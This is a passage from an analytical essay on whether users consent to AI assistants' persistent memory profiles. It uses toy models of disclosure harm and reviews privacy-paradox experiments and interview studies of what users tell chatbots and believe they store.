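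The most serious challenge to the second premise is that notice and an off switch are enough for consent. Axios reports OpenAI's view that users have full control over their memories. Samir Ahmed, who led the company's personalisation team, said it wanted people to "feel like they're in control", and that they could delete a memory, delete the associated chat or tell ChatGPT what to remember. Suppose a user knows that the assistant stores and combines what she tells it, can stop this in a few seconds, and keeps talking. Her choice then plausibly covers storage as well as the answer, just as someone who has opened a bar tab needn't authorise each drink.

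This reply works for a user who understood the notice, but it is much weaker for someone who closed the notice unread, since she has no such arrangement in mind when she asks about her sleep. The switch is also crude, because a person who wants the assistant to remember her camera but not her prescription must accept both, give up both, or inspect what it has stored. She also can't correct a stored detail she doesn't know about. An Axios reporter who asked ChatGPT for a picture based on its memories got one with a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married.

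Hartzog and colleagues object to opt-outs for a different reason. They describe Whole Foods shops where Amazon used cameras and sensors to bill customers as they walked out. Customers could avoid the palm scanner by using a QR code, or avoid the whole system by paying at a kiosk, and Amazon said it had no plans to use the video for advertising. Hartzog and colleagues still think the system does damage, because it gets a whole population used to being watched. That may be true, but an effect on society does not show that a shopper who knew about the kiosk and walked past it did not consent.

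### When the risk lies in the combination

Some facts are risky alone, such as the note about the antidepressant, which could reveal the prescription to a colleague. Many combinations are harmless. A person's vegetarianism and her taste for Nirvana, for example, reveal little more together than apart. The third premise therefore does not always hold.

It fits two dangers better. Enough ordinary details can identify a person who never gave her name, and they can also allow inferences, as with the sleep, the medicine and the unpaid leave. But much of the benefit also comes from combining details. The underwater photographer got a useful answer because ChatGPT could consider his camera, housing and flashes together. A small model with invented numbers helps separate these effects.

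Suppose that a user has 20 facts she might share. Each brings a benefit of 1, and each pair of shared facts does a harm of 0.15, because two facts can reveal something that neither reveals alone. If she judges each fact in isolation, she sees a benefit of 1 and no harm, since the harm comes only from pairs, and so she shares them all. The benefits total 20, but the facts form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, with a total harm of 28.5, which leaves her 8.5 worse off than if she had shared nothing.

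A more careful user notices that each new fact forms a pair with every earlier one. The seventh fact adds six pairs and a harm of 0.90, which is less than its benefit, but the eighth adds seven pairs and a harm of 1.05, which exceeds its benefit. She stops at seven, with a net gain of 3.85.

| Facts shared | Pairs | Benefit of the facts | Harm of the pairs | Net | Net if each pair also adds a benefit of 0.10 |
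|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 21 | 7 | 3.15 | 3.85 | 5.95 |
| 14 | 91 | 14 | 13.65 | 0.35 | 9.45 |
| 15 | 105 | 15 | 15.75 | −0.75 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 28.5 | −8.5 | 10.5 |

The first user gets no warning at the seventh fact, though each one after it leaves her worse off. Even if she stopped at the fourteenth to ask whether memory had been good for her overall, the answer would still be yes, by a small margin.

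The last column keeps the other assumptions but adds a benefit of 0.10 for each pair of facts, as might happen for the photographer. The pairs then add 19 in total, and sharing all 20 facts nets 10.5. The twentieth fact is still slightly worth sharing, so the user who ignored combinations made the best choice by luck. Whether judging disclosures one at a time hurts people therefore depends on how benefit and harm grow as facts accumulate, which is an empirical question.

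There isn't much evidence on the benefits of memory. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic) claims that an assistant's usefulness grows more than proportionally with its memory, but supports this with an analogy to the growth of networks, not measurements. There is a general reason to expect the growth to slow eventually. If data is used to make forecasts, and even a perfect forecast has only finite value, the returns to data must diminish at some stage. *Dynamic Privacy Choices* (Ichihashi, 2022) cites earlier work on this point in a footnote. For example, once the assistant knows all of the photographer's equipment, further messages about it add little.

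Harm may level off as well. Shota Ichihashi, an economist who wrote the paper at the Bank of Canada, models a platform trying to learn one fixed trait of a consumer. Her loss of privacy is the fall in the platform's uncertainty about that trait, measured as a variance. If the variance starts at 1 and each month's activity provides an observation with a noise variance of 1, it falls to 1/2 after the first month, 1/3 after the second and 1/4 after the third. She loses 0.50 in privacy in the first month, about 0.17 in the second and about 0.08 in the third, and the harm to her is each loss multiplied by how much she values privacy. Each further disclosure harms her less, whereas in the 20-fact model each harms her more.

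The two models describe different kinds of disclosure, and a real profile contains both. The assistant learns almost nothing new from a tenth request for vegetarian recipes, as in Ichihashi's model. The first mention of unpaid leave, after the insomnia and the medicine, is more like another of the 20 facts.

Better arithmetic might not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every step looks worth taking. But the highest settings are agony, and he would rather be at 0 than there with a fortune. He knows this because he can try out all the settings every week, but he still decides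 one step at a time when he needs to decide where to stop.

A user with a complete and accurate memory summary could have the same trouble if each new detail seemed too small to matter. She is better off than Quinn's self-torturer because she can delete details, but knowing more about the profile would not by itself give her a reason to stop at any particular point.

Even a net benefit of 10.5 does not mean she consented to the profile. A patient who recovers well after an operation she never agreed to still has grounds for complaint. At most, a net benefit lowers the standard that consent must meet.

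### Continued use as acceptance

One objection to the fourth premise is that continued use reveals a preference. The user sees the assistant draw on stored information about her month after month and keeps using it although she could stop, so presumably she prefers the service with the profile to no service. Economists routinely infer what people want from what they choose, often with good reason. The objection is even stronger when a user opens ChatGPT's memory summary, corrects one entry and leaves the rest alone, because she appears to have accepted the rest, or at least the part that the summary shows.

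For users who never look, staying is weaker evidence. In the first version of the 20-fact model, suppose the harm continues after the user leaves because the company still has the profile. This is realistic for some harms, such as a data breach, but not for an awkward remark in an answer, which she escapes by leaving. If she stays, her net is −8.5. If she leaves, she loses the benefits and keeps the harm, for a net of −28.5. She gets back to 0 only if she leaves and also deletes everything. A user who doesn't know how to delete everything, or doubts that deletion would work, will stay. Her staying shows that she prefers −8.5 to −28.5, not that she wanted the profile.

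Ichihashi reaches a similar result with a consumer who anticipates what the platform will do. The platform offers strong privacy protection at first, when each disclosure would otherwise harm her a lot, and commits in advance to weakening it over time. Once the platform knows a great deal about her, further use does her almost no additional harm, so she uses the service heavily. In the long run, however much she values her privacy, she has none, gets little overall benefit and is as active as possible. Ichihashi concludes that a person's current privacy choices are a poor guide to her preferences, because they depend on how much she has already revealed.

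He sees the same sequence at Facebook, which said in 2004 that it would not use cookies to collect private information. By 2020 it was using them to track people on its site and possibly beyond it. ChatGPT's memory has also expanded in stages, from separate notes to a synthesis of past chats. Engineers tend to build the simpler system first, so that order is not evidence of a strategy.

Ichihashi's consumer, however, joins the platform without being deceived. She could have refused to use it, but she expected to gain on balance over time. His result weakens continued use as evidence of consent, but a well-informed person could still agree to the whole arrangement at the start. In its basic form, the result also assumes that she can't delete past data. As deletion becomes easier and more complete, her continued use becomes stronger evidence of consent.

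Real users foresee much less. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) tests whether privacy choices reflect temptation or a reasonable response to uncertainty about risk, and finds that uncertainty explains them better. If he is right, continued use mostly shows what people do when they can't tell how dangerous a profile is, and is little evidence of what they would choose if they could. Experiments can measure how far people's behaviour differs from their stated concerns.

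### Why leaving gets harder

An assistant that knows little about its user is easy to replace. In the version of the model where pairs of facts bring benefits, a user who leaves after sharing 5 facts loses 6 units of benefit, 5 from the facts and 1 from their ten pairs. After sharing 20 facts, she would lose 39 units, six and a half times as much for four times as many facts. The Columbia Journalism Review (2026) quotes an OpenAI slogan, "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes." As the assistant becomes more useful in this way, the user also loses more by leaving.

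Starting over without a saved memory is hard partly because the user has to spend time explaining herself again. Wu observes that having to type in a card number or open a new account makes a big difference to whether people shop outside Amazon, even though those tasks take only a minute or two. Retelling a year of chats takes much longer, and the user may not remember what she said, because most of it came up in passing. She also can't retell the system's inferences about her if she has never seen them.

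A new assistant starts with less information about the user. The photographer who moves to a rival will get a generic shopping list again until he has described his equipment. He is comparing an assistant he has used for a year with one he has used for a day, so even a better system can look worse for the first few weeks. Someone who tries it for an afternoon and goes back has mainly seen the effect of that missing information.

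Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes today's personalisation as centred on platforms and fragmented across tools, so context doesn't follow the user. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* reports that Google's Gemini can now import memories and conversations from competing assistants. Users then have less to repeat, although copying a profile to a second company does not remove it from the first.

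Concern for privacy can be a reason to stay with a platform. In a 2020 version of *Dynamic Privacy Choices*, Ichihashi finds that when platforms compete, a consumer is more willing to use the one on which she has already lost her privacy. That platform can learn little more about her, whereas joining a new one would mean giving up her privacy again. Competition therefore protects her less than one might hope. He also finds that letting consumers erase past data may make them better off, while forcing a platform to commit to strict privacy rules can backfire in the long run, because people share more when they feel protected.

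Users keep the right to withdraw, but each useful conversation adds to what they would lose by using it, even if nobody changes a setting. They lose the least by refusing in the first weeks, when the assistant has hardly any profile of them.

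## The privacy paradox: experiments and explanations

The privacy paradox is the reported gap between how concerned people say they are about privacy and what they do to protect it. The literature review *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015) traces the term to 2001. As a typical example, it contrasts surveys that find internet users highly concerned about the use of their personal information with a study in which users valued their browsing history at about 7 euros, the price of a Big Mac meal.

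The explanation of this gap affects whether continued use of an assistant with memory counts as acceptance of the profile. If people disclose because they don't know the risk or think resistance is pointless, their continued use is poor evidence that they accept it.

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for two claims. One is that people who worry about privacy still disclose a great deal. The other is that worry makes no difference to how much people disclose. There is good evidence for the first claim and much less for the second.

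### A sales bot in Berlin

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) describes an experiment from December 2000. In a computer room at Humboldt University, 206 volunteers, nearly all of them students, shopped online for a camera or a winter jacket. They spent their own money, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60 percent discount. A shopping bot called Luci offered them 56 multiple-choice questions, each with a "no answer" button, and ranked the products by their replies. Some questions concerned the zoom or the jacket size. The researchers deliberately included others that a shop had no good reason to ask, such as how photogenic or conceited the shopper was.

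Everyone first signed a privacy statement. One version named the shopper's rights under EU law. A harsher one warned that the data would go to an anonymous entity and that the researchers didn't know how the entity would use them.

The analysis covered 171 people, who answered 85.8 percent of the questions on average. A questionnaire had sorted them into four groups by their attitude to privacy. The "privacy fundamentalists", who objected to almost every kind of disclosure, still answered 86 percent, about ten percentage points less than the least concerned group. The harsher statement made no significant difference to the answers.

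Luci had also asked for each shopper's home address before the questions began, without giving a reason. Spiekermann and colleagues published counts that can be used to compare this request with the conversation that followed. The index in the last column gives more weight to answers to questions that an earlier panel had found improper, unimportant or hard to answer.

| Attitude group | People | Gave home address | In the top band for disclosure to the bot |
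|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally concerned | 42 | 64% | 100% |
| Concerned about being identified | 34 | 24% | 97% |
| Averse to being profiled | 45 | 36% | 78% |
| Privacy fundamentalists | 50 | 26% | 78% |

About a quarter of the fundamentalists gave their address, which surprised Spiekermann and colleagues. But the least concerned shoppers gave theirs more than twice as often, so attitudes predicted this choice rather well. They predicted much less about what shoppers told the bot. The address request stood alone and plainly concerned the shopper's identity, whereas the bot's questions came one at a time while it was helping her find a jacket. Telling an assistant about an antidepressant while asking about sleep is more like answering the bot's questions than giving an address.

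Part of the difference may be sensible, since a person can guard her address and still not mind telling a bot that she photographs birthday parties. The researchers had also warned everyone that the search engine would not work properly without truthful answers. The shoppers who disliked profiling seem to have taken this seriously, since they kept stopping to check whether their answers had improved the recommendations. By the end they had answered about as many questions as the fundamentalists.

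### Intentions, pizza and friends' addresses

A general questionnaire about privacy may be a poor predictor of whether someone will tell a bot her jacket size. In 2007 Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne instead asked students how willing they were to give a marketer particular personal details. Weeks later, someone posing as a market researcher asked them for details of the same kinds, and they gave far more than they had said they would. The samples were small, but the study compared what students disclosed with their own predictions, which is a closer comparison than the Berlin study made.

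*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, which first circulated in 2017. It followed 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were given a digital wallet and $100 in bitcoin. The researchers asked the students for friends' email addresses and offered half of the students, chosen at random, a pizza to share. Some students protected their friends by entering false addresses, but the offer of pizza sharply reduced the proportion who did so.

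Small obstacles also affected students' choices. The wallets differed in how far they exposed a student's transactions to companies, the government or the public, and the sign-up page listed them in random order. That order influenced which wallet students chose, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up privacy, and telling them more about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences. Athey and colleagues conclude that notice and choice are unlikely to protect people.

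The pizza result is weaker evidence of how students valued their own privacy, because the privacy they gave up was their friends'. It is closer to the case of the user who tells her assistant about Daniel's drinking. If a slice of pizza is enough to make people careless with a friend's address, they will probably also share a friend's troubles carelessly when an assistant offers useful advice.

### The price of an anonymous gift card

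The studies so far measured how much people disclose. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, asked whether people have a stable preference that such behaviour could reveal. Their research assistants stopped women entering two clothing shops in a Pittsburgh-area mall and offered them a gift card for filling in a short survey, and 349 took part. The card held either $10 or $12, and the researchers could link purchases to the shopper's name only if they were made with the $12 card.

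Some women received either an anonymous card or an identified card worth $2 more, and could then swap it for the other. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1 percent kept it, while only 9.7 percent of those who started with the identified card gave up the $2 to become anonymous. Other women chose between the two cards, and 42.2 percent took the anonymous one when the description sheet listed it first, compared with 26.7 percent when it was listed second. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

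Standard economics predicts that the women who could swap would choose each card at the same rate, whichever one they started with. The researchers had assigned the starting cards at random, and each woman could leave the mall with either $10 and anonymity or $12 without it. The women also understood the cards. When another group could choose an anonymous card that also held more money, 95.7 percent took it. Switching took almost no effort, since both bins of cards were within reach.

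So an observer who saw only the women with identified cards would think that about one in ten cared enough about privacy to pay $2 for it, while one who saw only those with anonymous cards would put the share at more than half. Neither figure is the true one, which weakens the case for reading continued use as acceptance, and equally for taking the higher figure as proof of what people really want. If many users leave an assistant's memory on, part of the reason may be that it was on by default.

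Acquisti and colleagues suspect that the effect reinforces itself. People who feel they have little privacy would value it less and sell it more readily, which would leave them feeling they have even less. The experiment was too short to test this. It also involved only $2 and the purchases on one card, and people might think harder about a profile that covers years of their lives.

The same gap appears when people put a price on their privacy. Winegar and Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019). The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would want $80 to allow access. That ratio is 16 to 1, while studies of other goods often find about 2 to 1. The amounts are probably imprecise because nobody had to pay. But respondents asked for significantly more when the survey mentioned health data than when it mentioned demographic data,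 which suggests that they weren't answering at random.

Experiments with real purchases have produced conflicting results on whether people will pay for privacy. In one that Cofone cites, shoppers bought from the cheaper of two otherwise identical stores even though it asked for more sensitive data, and showed no preference when the prices were equal. In one that Acquisti and colleagues cite, shoppers paid moderately more at stores with better privacy protection, but only when information about privacy was prominent as they chose. Someone asking an AI assistant about her sleep usually sees no such information.

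### How well worry predicts behaviour

In a 2017 meta-analysis, Lemi Baruh and colleagues pooled 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who worried more about privacy used online services less, shared less information and took more steps to protect themselves. Social networks were a partial exception, because worry did not predict whether people used them.

The relationships were weak. The correlation between worry and sharing was about −0.13, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 54% of the more worried half would also be in the half that shares less, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

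By the same arithmetic, learning that a person shares more than most would lower the chance that she worries more than most from 50 percent to 46 percent. An assistant company can therefore infer almost nothing about how much a user worries about privacy from how much she shares alone.

Tobias Dienlin, Philipp Masur and Sabine Trepte interviewed a representative sample of 1,403 Germans three times, six months apart, so they could compare each person with herself as well as with others. People who worried more about privacy than others shared slightly less information, and the same person shared slightly less when she was more worried than usual. But greater worry at one interview did not predict less sharing at the next. Either the effect of worry fades within six months or something else, such as a news story about a data breach, briefly changes both worry and sharing.

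This evidence counts against the claim that worry makes no difference. But it is compatible with the finding that worried people disclose a lot, since a correlation doesn't measure the overall amount. A population could share nearly everything while its most anxious members shared slightly less, and the Berlin shoppers came close to that. Much of the evidence also comes from people's own reports of what they share, which may be more consistent than their behaviour.

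### The privacy calculus

Economists and management researchers often explain disclosure as a privacy calculus, in which a person compares the benefits of sharing something with the expected risks. Under this theory, a user who worries about privacy but talks freely to her assistant is consistent, because she dislikes the risk but thinks the help outweighs it. The theory predicts that people will share more when the benefit rises or the risk falls, and that they will make the same choice when neither changes.

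The Berlin shoppers who kept checking their recommendations behaved much as the theory describes. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, a study of users of the Chinese payment app Alipay, found no relationship between people's stated concern and how often they let outside services on the app read their data. But the more concerned users also benefited more from those services, which could have offset their greater concern. Use may even increase concern, since someone who has told an assistant about her health, job and marriage has more to worry about than someone who only converts ounces to grams.

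The gift card experiment is the main difficulty for privacy calculus theory, because the card people started with affected their choice even though the benefit and the potential harm to privacy stayed the same. The theory also requires people to estimate that harm, and Acquisti and colleagues point out that people often cannot tell how large it would be, when it would come or how likely it is.

Where the theory holds, it supports treating continued use as a form of consent, but only to what the user weighed. The photographer who likes having his equipment remembered has made a trade, but continued use doesn't show that a user has consented to a combined profile he has never thought about.

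### Temptation or uncertainty

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a user wants help with her sleep tonight. In invented numbers, the benefit of that help is 5, the eventual harm from revealing that she takes an antidepressant is 8, and she halves the weight of anything that isn't immediate. Tonight she compares 5 with 4 and mentions the antidepressant. If she had made the decision last week, she would have halved both figures, compared 2.5 with 4, and chosen not to mention it.

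Uncertainty can produce the same disclosure without any weakness of will. A user who gives future harm its full weight but thinks it has only an even chance of happening also compares a benefit of 5 with an expected harm of 4. If she learned the chance was nine in ten, the expected harm would rise to 7.2 and she would leave the prescription out.

These accounts imply different remedies. A tempted person who knows her weakness wants to limit her future choices, as a dieter does by keeping no junk food in the house. An uncertain person wants to keep her options open until she knows more. Cofone, who favours the uncertainty account, used this difference to test the two accounts on 357 Americans.

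In one experiment, participants could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher with no publication. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website, and all the vouchers arrived on the same date. When waiting was free, 22 percent waited, compared with 14 percent when waiting cost a dollar and 61 percent when choosing at once cost a dollar. Cofone takes the large shift towards waiting as a sign that people value flexibility.

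This evidence is too thin to support the conclusion. Some people will wait for an extra dollar simply because they want the bigger voucher. The people who gave up a dollar are more informative, but the groups hardly differ on that measure. 17 of 118 people paid to keep their options open, and 12 of 120 paid to lock in privacy. A difference of five people could easily be chance. Cofone acknowledges that these numbers are small, and that people may be tempted to use an app that then collects their data, even if disclosure itself does not tempt them. That seems closer to the situation of someone who can't sleep and has an AI assistant at hand.

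*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that uncertainty matters. Its 610 online participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or give an AI system personal data to get a basket worth 35. If the data leaked, a pricing algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more. A neutral group gave the AI the same data but faced an ordinary lottery with the same possible loss. Any difference between the groups would therefore reflect the leak rather than the money.

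When participants knew that the chance of loss was 30 percent, about half of each group used the AI. When they knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent, 56 percent of the neutral group used it, compared with 42 percent of those whose preferences about money and risk were at stake and 34 percent of those whose age, gender and income were. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Money alone cannot explain why people held back, because the AI basket was worth 26 coins on average at a 30 percent risk, and even at 50 percent it was worth 20, the same as the standard basket.

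Uncertainty made these participants disclose less, whereas Cofone uses it to explain why people disclose so much. The difference is probably that Erlei and colleagues told participants about the risk and put limits on it. People become cautious when they are told that their data may leak with unknown probability, but they may not consider the risk at all if nobody mentions it, which is more often the case for users of assistants.

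The participants also bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. Erlei and colleagues expected lower bids from people who had used the AI, since accepting the risk suggested that they minded it less. Instead, the AI users bid more than those who had refused (17.7 coins against 13.6), and more than the most they could gain from the better basket, 15 coins. The neutral group made similar bids, so the result probably reflects a dislike of gambles in general. Even so, people who had accepted the risk wanted protection from it at least as much as those who had refused.

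If temptation is the better explanation, continued use shows what a person wants when she asks for help, and she might prefer a rule that overrode that desire. If uncertainty is the better explanation, continued use is a provisional guess that could become something like consent once she learned how the company uses the profile, provided she could still withdraw what she had told the assistant.

### Resignation

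Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offer a bleaker explanation in "The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation" (2019). Resigned people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with policies that few people can understand. In 2015, Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American adults and found that 58 percent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little.

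Resigned and indifferent users behave the same way when they have no protection they believe will work. If they are offered such protection, resigned users should take it and indifferent users should not bother. The bids for the label fit this prediction, as does the mall experiment, where nearly everyone chose anonymity when it cost nothing. But neither study measured whether participants felt resigned, so the results don't show how common resignation is.

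More information about an assistant's memory helps an uncertain user decide, but it may only confirm to a resigned user that she was right to give up. In the 2015 survey, people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned.

A person who keeps using a service out of resignation has stopped looking for an alternative, but she has not consented, just as a tenant may stop reporting a broken lift without agreeing that it should stay broken. Resignation probably explains less about assistant memory than about tracking by advertisers, because a user can switch memory off and keep the assistant. It would explain why she leaves memory on only if she believed that switching it off changes little.

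### General attitudes and particular choices

In "The Myth of the Privacy Paradox" (2021), Daniel Solove argues that there is no paradox to explain, because surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while experiments record decisions about risks in particular settings. A shopper may decide that nobody will use the fact that she photographs birthdays to hurt her. That doesn't mean she places little value on privacy, just as crossing a quiet road doesn't mean she places little value on her life.

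If he is right, general attitudes should predict specific judgements poorly even when nobody is offering a reward. A survey described in *PrivacySIM* (2026) supports this. Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate how appropriate it would be to share chat histories in invented situations. The ratings varied sharply with who would receive the chats and why, and participants' general attitudes to privacy predicted them only weakly. Temptation can't explain that weak link, because participants were only rating situations on a slider. The users' consent raised the ratings but did not fully offset an objectionable recipient and purpose.

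People can even judge a single disclosure in two ways. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri and Carrington (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans about telling assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their disabilities. Participants applied opposite norms to the same disclosure, depending on whether they thought of the recipient as a chatbot that wouldn't judge them or as a company that would hold their data. Twelve interviews cannot show how widespread this is. But people may think of the company when they answer a survey question and of the chatbot when they talk to it. If so, they could be honest both times and still look inconsistent.

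People's willingness to share data depends partly on how it will be used. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* found that people became reluctant to share their data when the possibility of someone later making money from it was prominent. Concern about more parties gaining access did not fully account for this reluctance. Some people may have objected to others profiting from their data.

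Solove's criticism works best against studies like the one in Berlin, which compared people's broad attitudes with the answers they gave a camera shop. It works less well against Norberg and her co-authors, who asked about particular details and still found that people disclosed more than they had intended. The gift card results are also hard for him to explain, because the women with different starting cards faced the same risk in the same mall.

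Applied to consent, his argument implies that a user's continued use of an assistant does not show that she is indifferent to privacy, nor does her general concern about privacy show that she objects to a particular note.

### Experiments on assistants with memory

The gap between what people say about privacy and what they do appears with chatbots too. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that users feel unsure how secure their chats are, yet type in health conditions and even passport numbers. Participants who consider themselves privacy-conscious often disclose sensitive facts indirectly. These findings don't isolate the effect of memory, which would require comparing people whose assistant remembers with people whose assistant does not.

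In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) made that comparison at Google DeepMind with 992 people. Each person talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another group's received a profile based on a survey, and the control group's model started afresh each day.

People whose model had memory did not describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the control group did. The researchers also counted personal disclosures in the messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group, or roughly 0.6 and 1.0 over the five days. The effect is small and may not be real, because this was an exploratory result among many comparisons and the difference in average counts, 3.34 against 3.04, narrowly missed significance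 after correction.

It would still matter for consent, because people would be disclosing more without seeing their conversations as more revealing. There is also an innocent explanation. An assistant that has stored a user's account of yesterday's quarrel with a sister can ask how the sister is today, and a polite answer contains another personal detail.

By the end of the week, participants also found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI than they had at the start, and memory made no significant difference to this. The study had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so Akbulut and colleagues cannot be certain that the conversations caused the change. If the conversations did cause it, the privacy paradox could shrink over time because people's stated concern falls to match their behaviour. In that case, if a survey found long-standing users comfortable with memory,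 their comfort would be partly a result of using an assistant.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) compared each participant's sessions with memory on and off. In this small pilot of 30 sessions per participant, the assistant could read summaries of earlier conversations for five sessions, then could not for the next five. Participants knew that its access would vary, but not when. The researchers recorded when a system first correctly inferred each of eight personal attributes, such as location. For every participant, more of these first inferences came while memory was on. This agrees with the DeepMind count, though a correct inference may depend on how the assistant steers the conversation as well as on how much the person chooses to reveal.

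By contrast, *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) found that people disclosed less to a robot that talked about its past conversations, which the researchers had invented, than to a more reserved one. The researchers suggest privacy as one possible reason, since the robot had made it obvious that it might repeat what people told it. An assistant that uses its memory only to help doesn't make that risk obvious. Users may disclose more when they notice that memory is helping them and less when they notice that it could expose them, but nobody has yet tested both effects on the same assistant.

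Controls might encourage disclosure as well. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) recounts an older experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues, in which participants disclosed more sensitive information if they could decide which of their survey answers the researchers would publish. A delete button could have a similar effect on people who talk to an assistant. Disclosing more would be reasonable if the button removed everything, but less so if a deleted fact survived in a past chat or a connected app.

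### Where the older results may not carry over

Most of Luci's personal questions had little to do with finding a good camera, so shoppers could skip them and lose almost nothing. An assistant user who leaves out the antidepressant may get worse advice about her sleep. Because she has a much better reason to disclose than the shoppers had, the same amount of disclosure is weaker evidence that she doesn't mind sharing the information. Applying the older experiments to assistant users may therefore overstate their indifference to privacy.

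Results from social networks are hard to transfer to assistants for a different reason. People post on networks for others to see, and someone worried about privacy may stay because all her friends are there. An assistant has no comparable audience, so worry might be a better predictor of using an assistant than of joining a network. The meta-analysis can't test this because its studies predate chatbots with memory.

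The stakes in the experiments were also small. The better basket in the AI experiment was worth 30 cents more than the standard one, and the gift cards differed by $2. The participants were mostly students, mall shoppers and people who take online surveys for pay. The survey-takers regularly trade information about themselves for money, and people who hate doing that are unlikely to sign up. Little of this evidence concerns people in distress who need an answer that night.

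The effect of the starting point is more likely to carry over to AI assistants, because people tend to keep what they already have in many situations outside shops, and an assistant's memory also starts either on or off.

Background synthesis is the hardest case to study with these methods. Every experiment on shoppers recorded how people responded to a specific request, such as to give an address or link their name to a card. When an assistant infers from a year of chats that a user is going through a difficult time, it makes no request, and she never decides whether to disclose that information. Researchers therefore have no behaviour to compare with her stated concern.

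## What users disclose, what they expect and what is stored

Researchers have interviewed users about what they tell chatbots and what they believe happens to it afterwards. Since early 2026, researchers have also published audits of the memories ChatGPT saves, using chat histories that users donated. Three audits found that ChatGPT wrote nearly all of these memories without the user telling it to. The audits differ widely on how sensitive the memories are, mostly because they define sensitivity differently.

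### Why people confide in chatbots

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots before ChatGPT had persistent memory. All of them considered whether the chatbot could help. One man gave ChatGPT his detailed diagnosis only after checking that it could explain his medical results. Another told a chatbot that he missed his dead brother, and shared many memories of him in response to its repeated questions. One woman pasted in only parts of her CV because selecting the whole document was too much trouble. Nine participants were resigned, reasoning that other companies and public bodies already had the same information.

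As a precaution, 15 of the 19 participants withheld, disguised or falsified some information. This could make the answers less useful. One man who asked for financial advice without revealing his family's income got answers too general to help, so he ended the conversation. Eight participants accepted the risk to get the benefit, and two of them said "you can't have it both ways".

People also tell chatbots things they would keep from other people. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of software for improving health habits, found that participants wrote about anxiety and the death of a relative, partly because they didn't want to bother their friends. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, an autistic participant who worried about being judged for oversharing felt safer confiding in an AI. Another participant filtered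 their words less with an AI than they might with a therapist.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) gives a sense of anonymity as another reason people disclose. It also found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who disclosed more. The direction of causation is unclear, since unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion and confide in it. If so, some of the most revealing conversations come from people who are poorly placed to consider what the system will store.

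People can confide in a chatbot without mistaking it for something human. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans in the summer of 2025 who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Most believed that an AI could not share their feelings or care about them. They still disclosed more than they otherwise would have, because the chatbot seemed to understand their situation in depth and helped them with it.

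Reminding such users that the assistant is only a machine would therefore probably do little to make them more careful. Memory might also encourage disclosure because it helps an assistant better understand a user's situation, though the five-day Google DeepMind experiment found at most a small effect.

### What people believe an assistant keeps

People who confide in a chatbot for these reasons may have no clear idea what it will store. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some believed it lasted for only one conversation, and others thought the company trained the model on their chats. A third group, often people with technical experience, thought the system summarised their chats or extracted points to keep separately, which is close to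 how saved memories work. Many admitted they didn't know, and one was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory.

The belief that memory ends with the conversation was correct when ChatGPT launched, and it is still roughly correct for users who have switched memory off. For everyone else, it is probably the mistake that most undermines consent, because people who think their words are gone once they close the window cannot knowingly authorise anyone to keep them. They may also rely on starting a new chat, as some participants did to "reset" ChatGPT when it got stuck on a bad instruction, but a new chat does not remove a saved memory.

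A user who believes that every chat becomes part of the model may withhold harmless details that would have helped her. She may also see no point in deleting a memory, because she thinks the model has already learned it. One participant understood deletion but doubted that it removed the data from the company's database. Another chose to turn memory on but never opened the page for managing it, so he had no idea what it had stored.

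A sample of 18 young, well-educated people cannot show how common each belief is, but the 2023 interviews had similar results. Eight of the 19 participants in those interviews thought ChatGPT looked up answers on the internet or in a database, four regarded it as something like magic, and most did not know that they could stop OpenAI from training on their chats.

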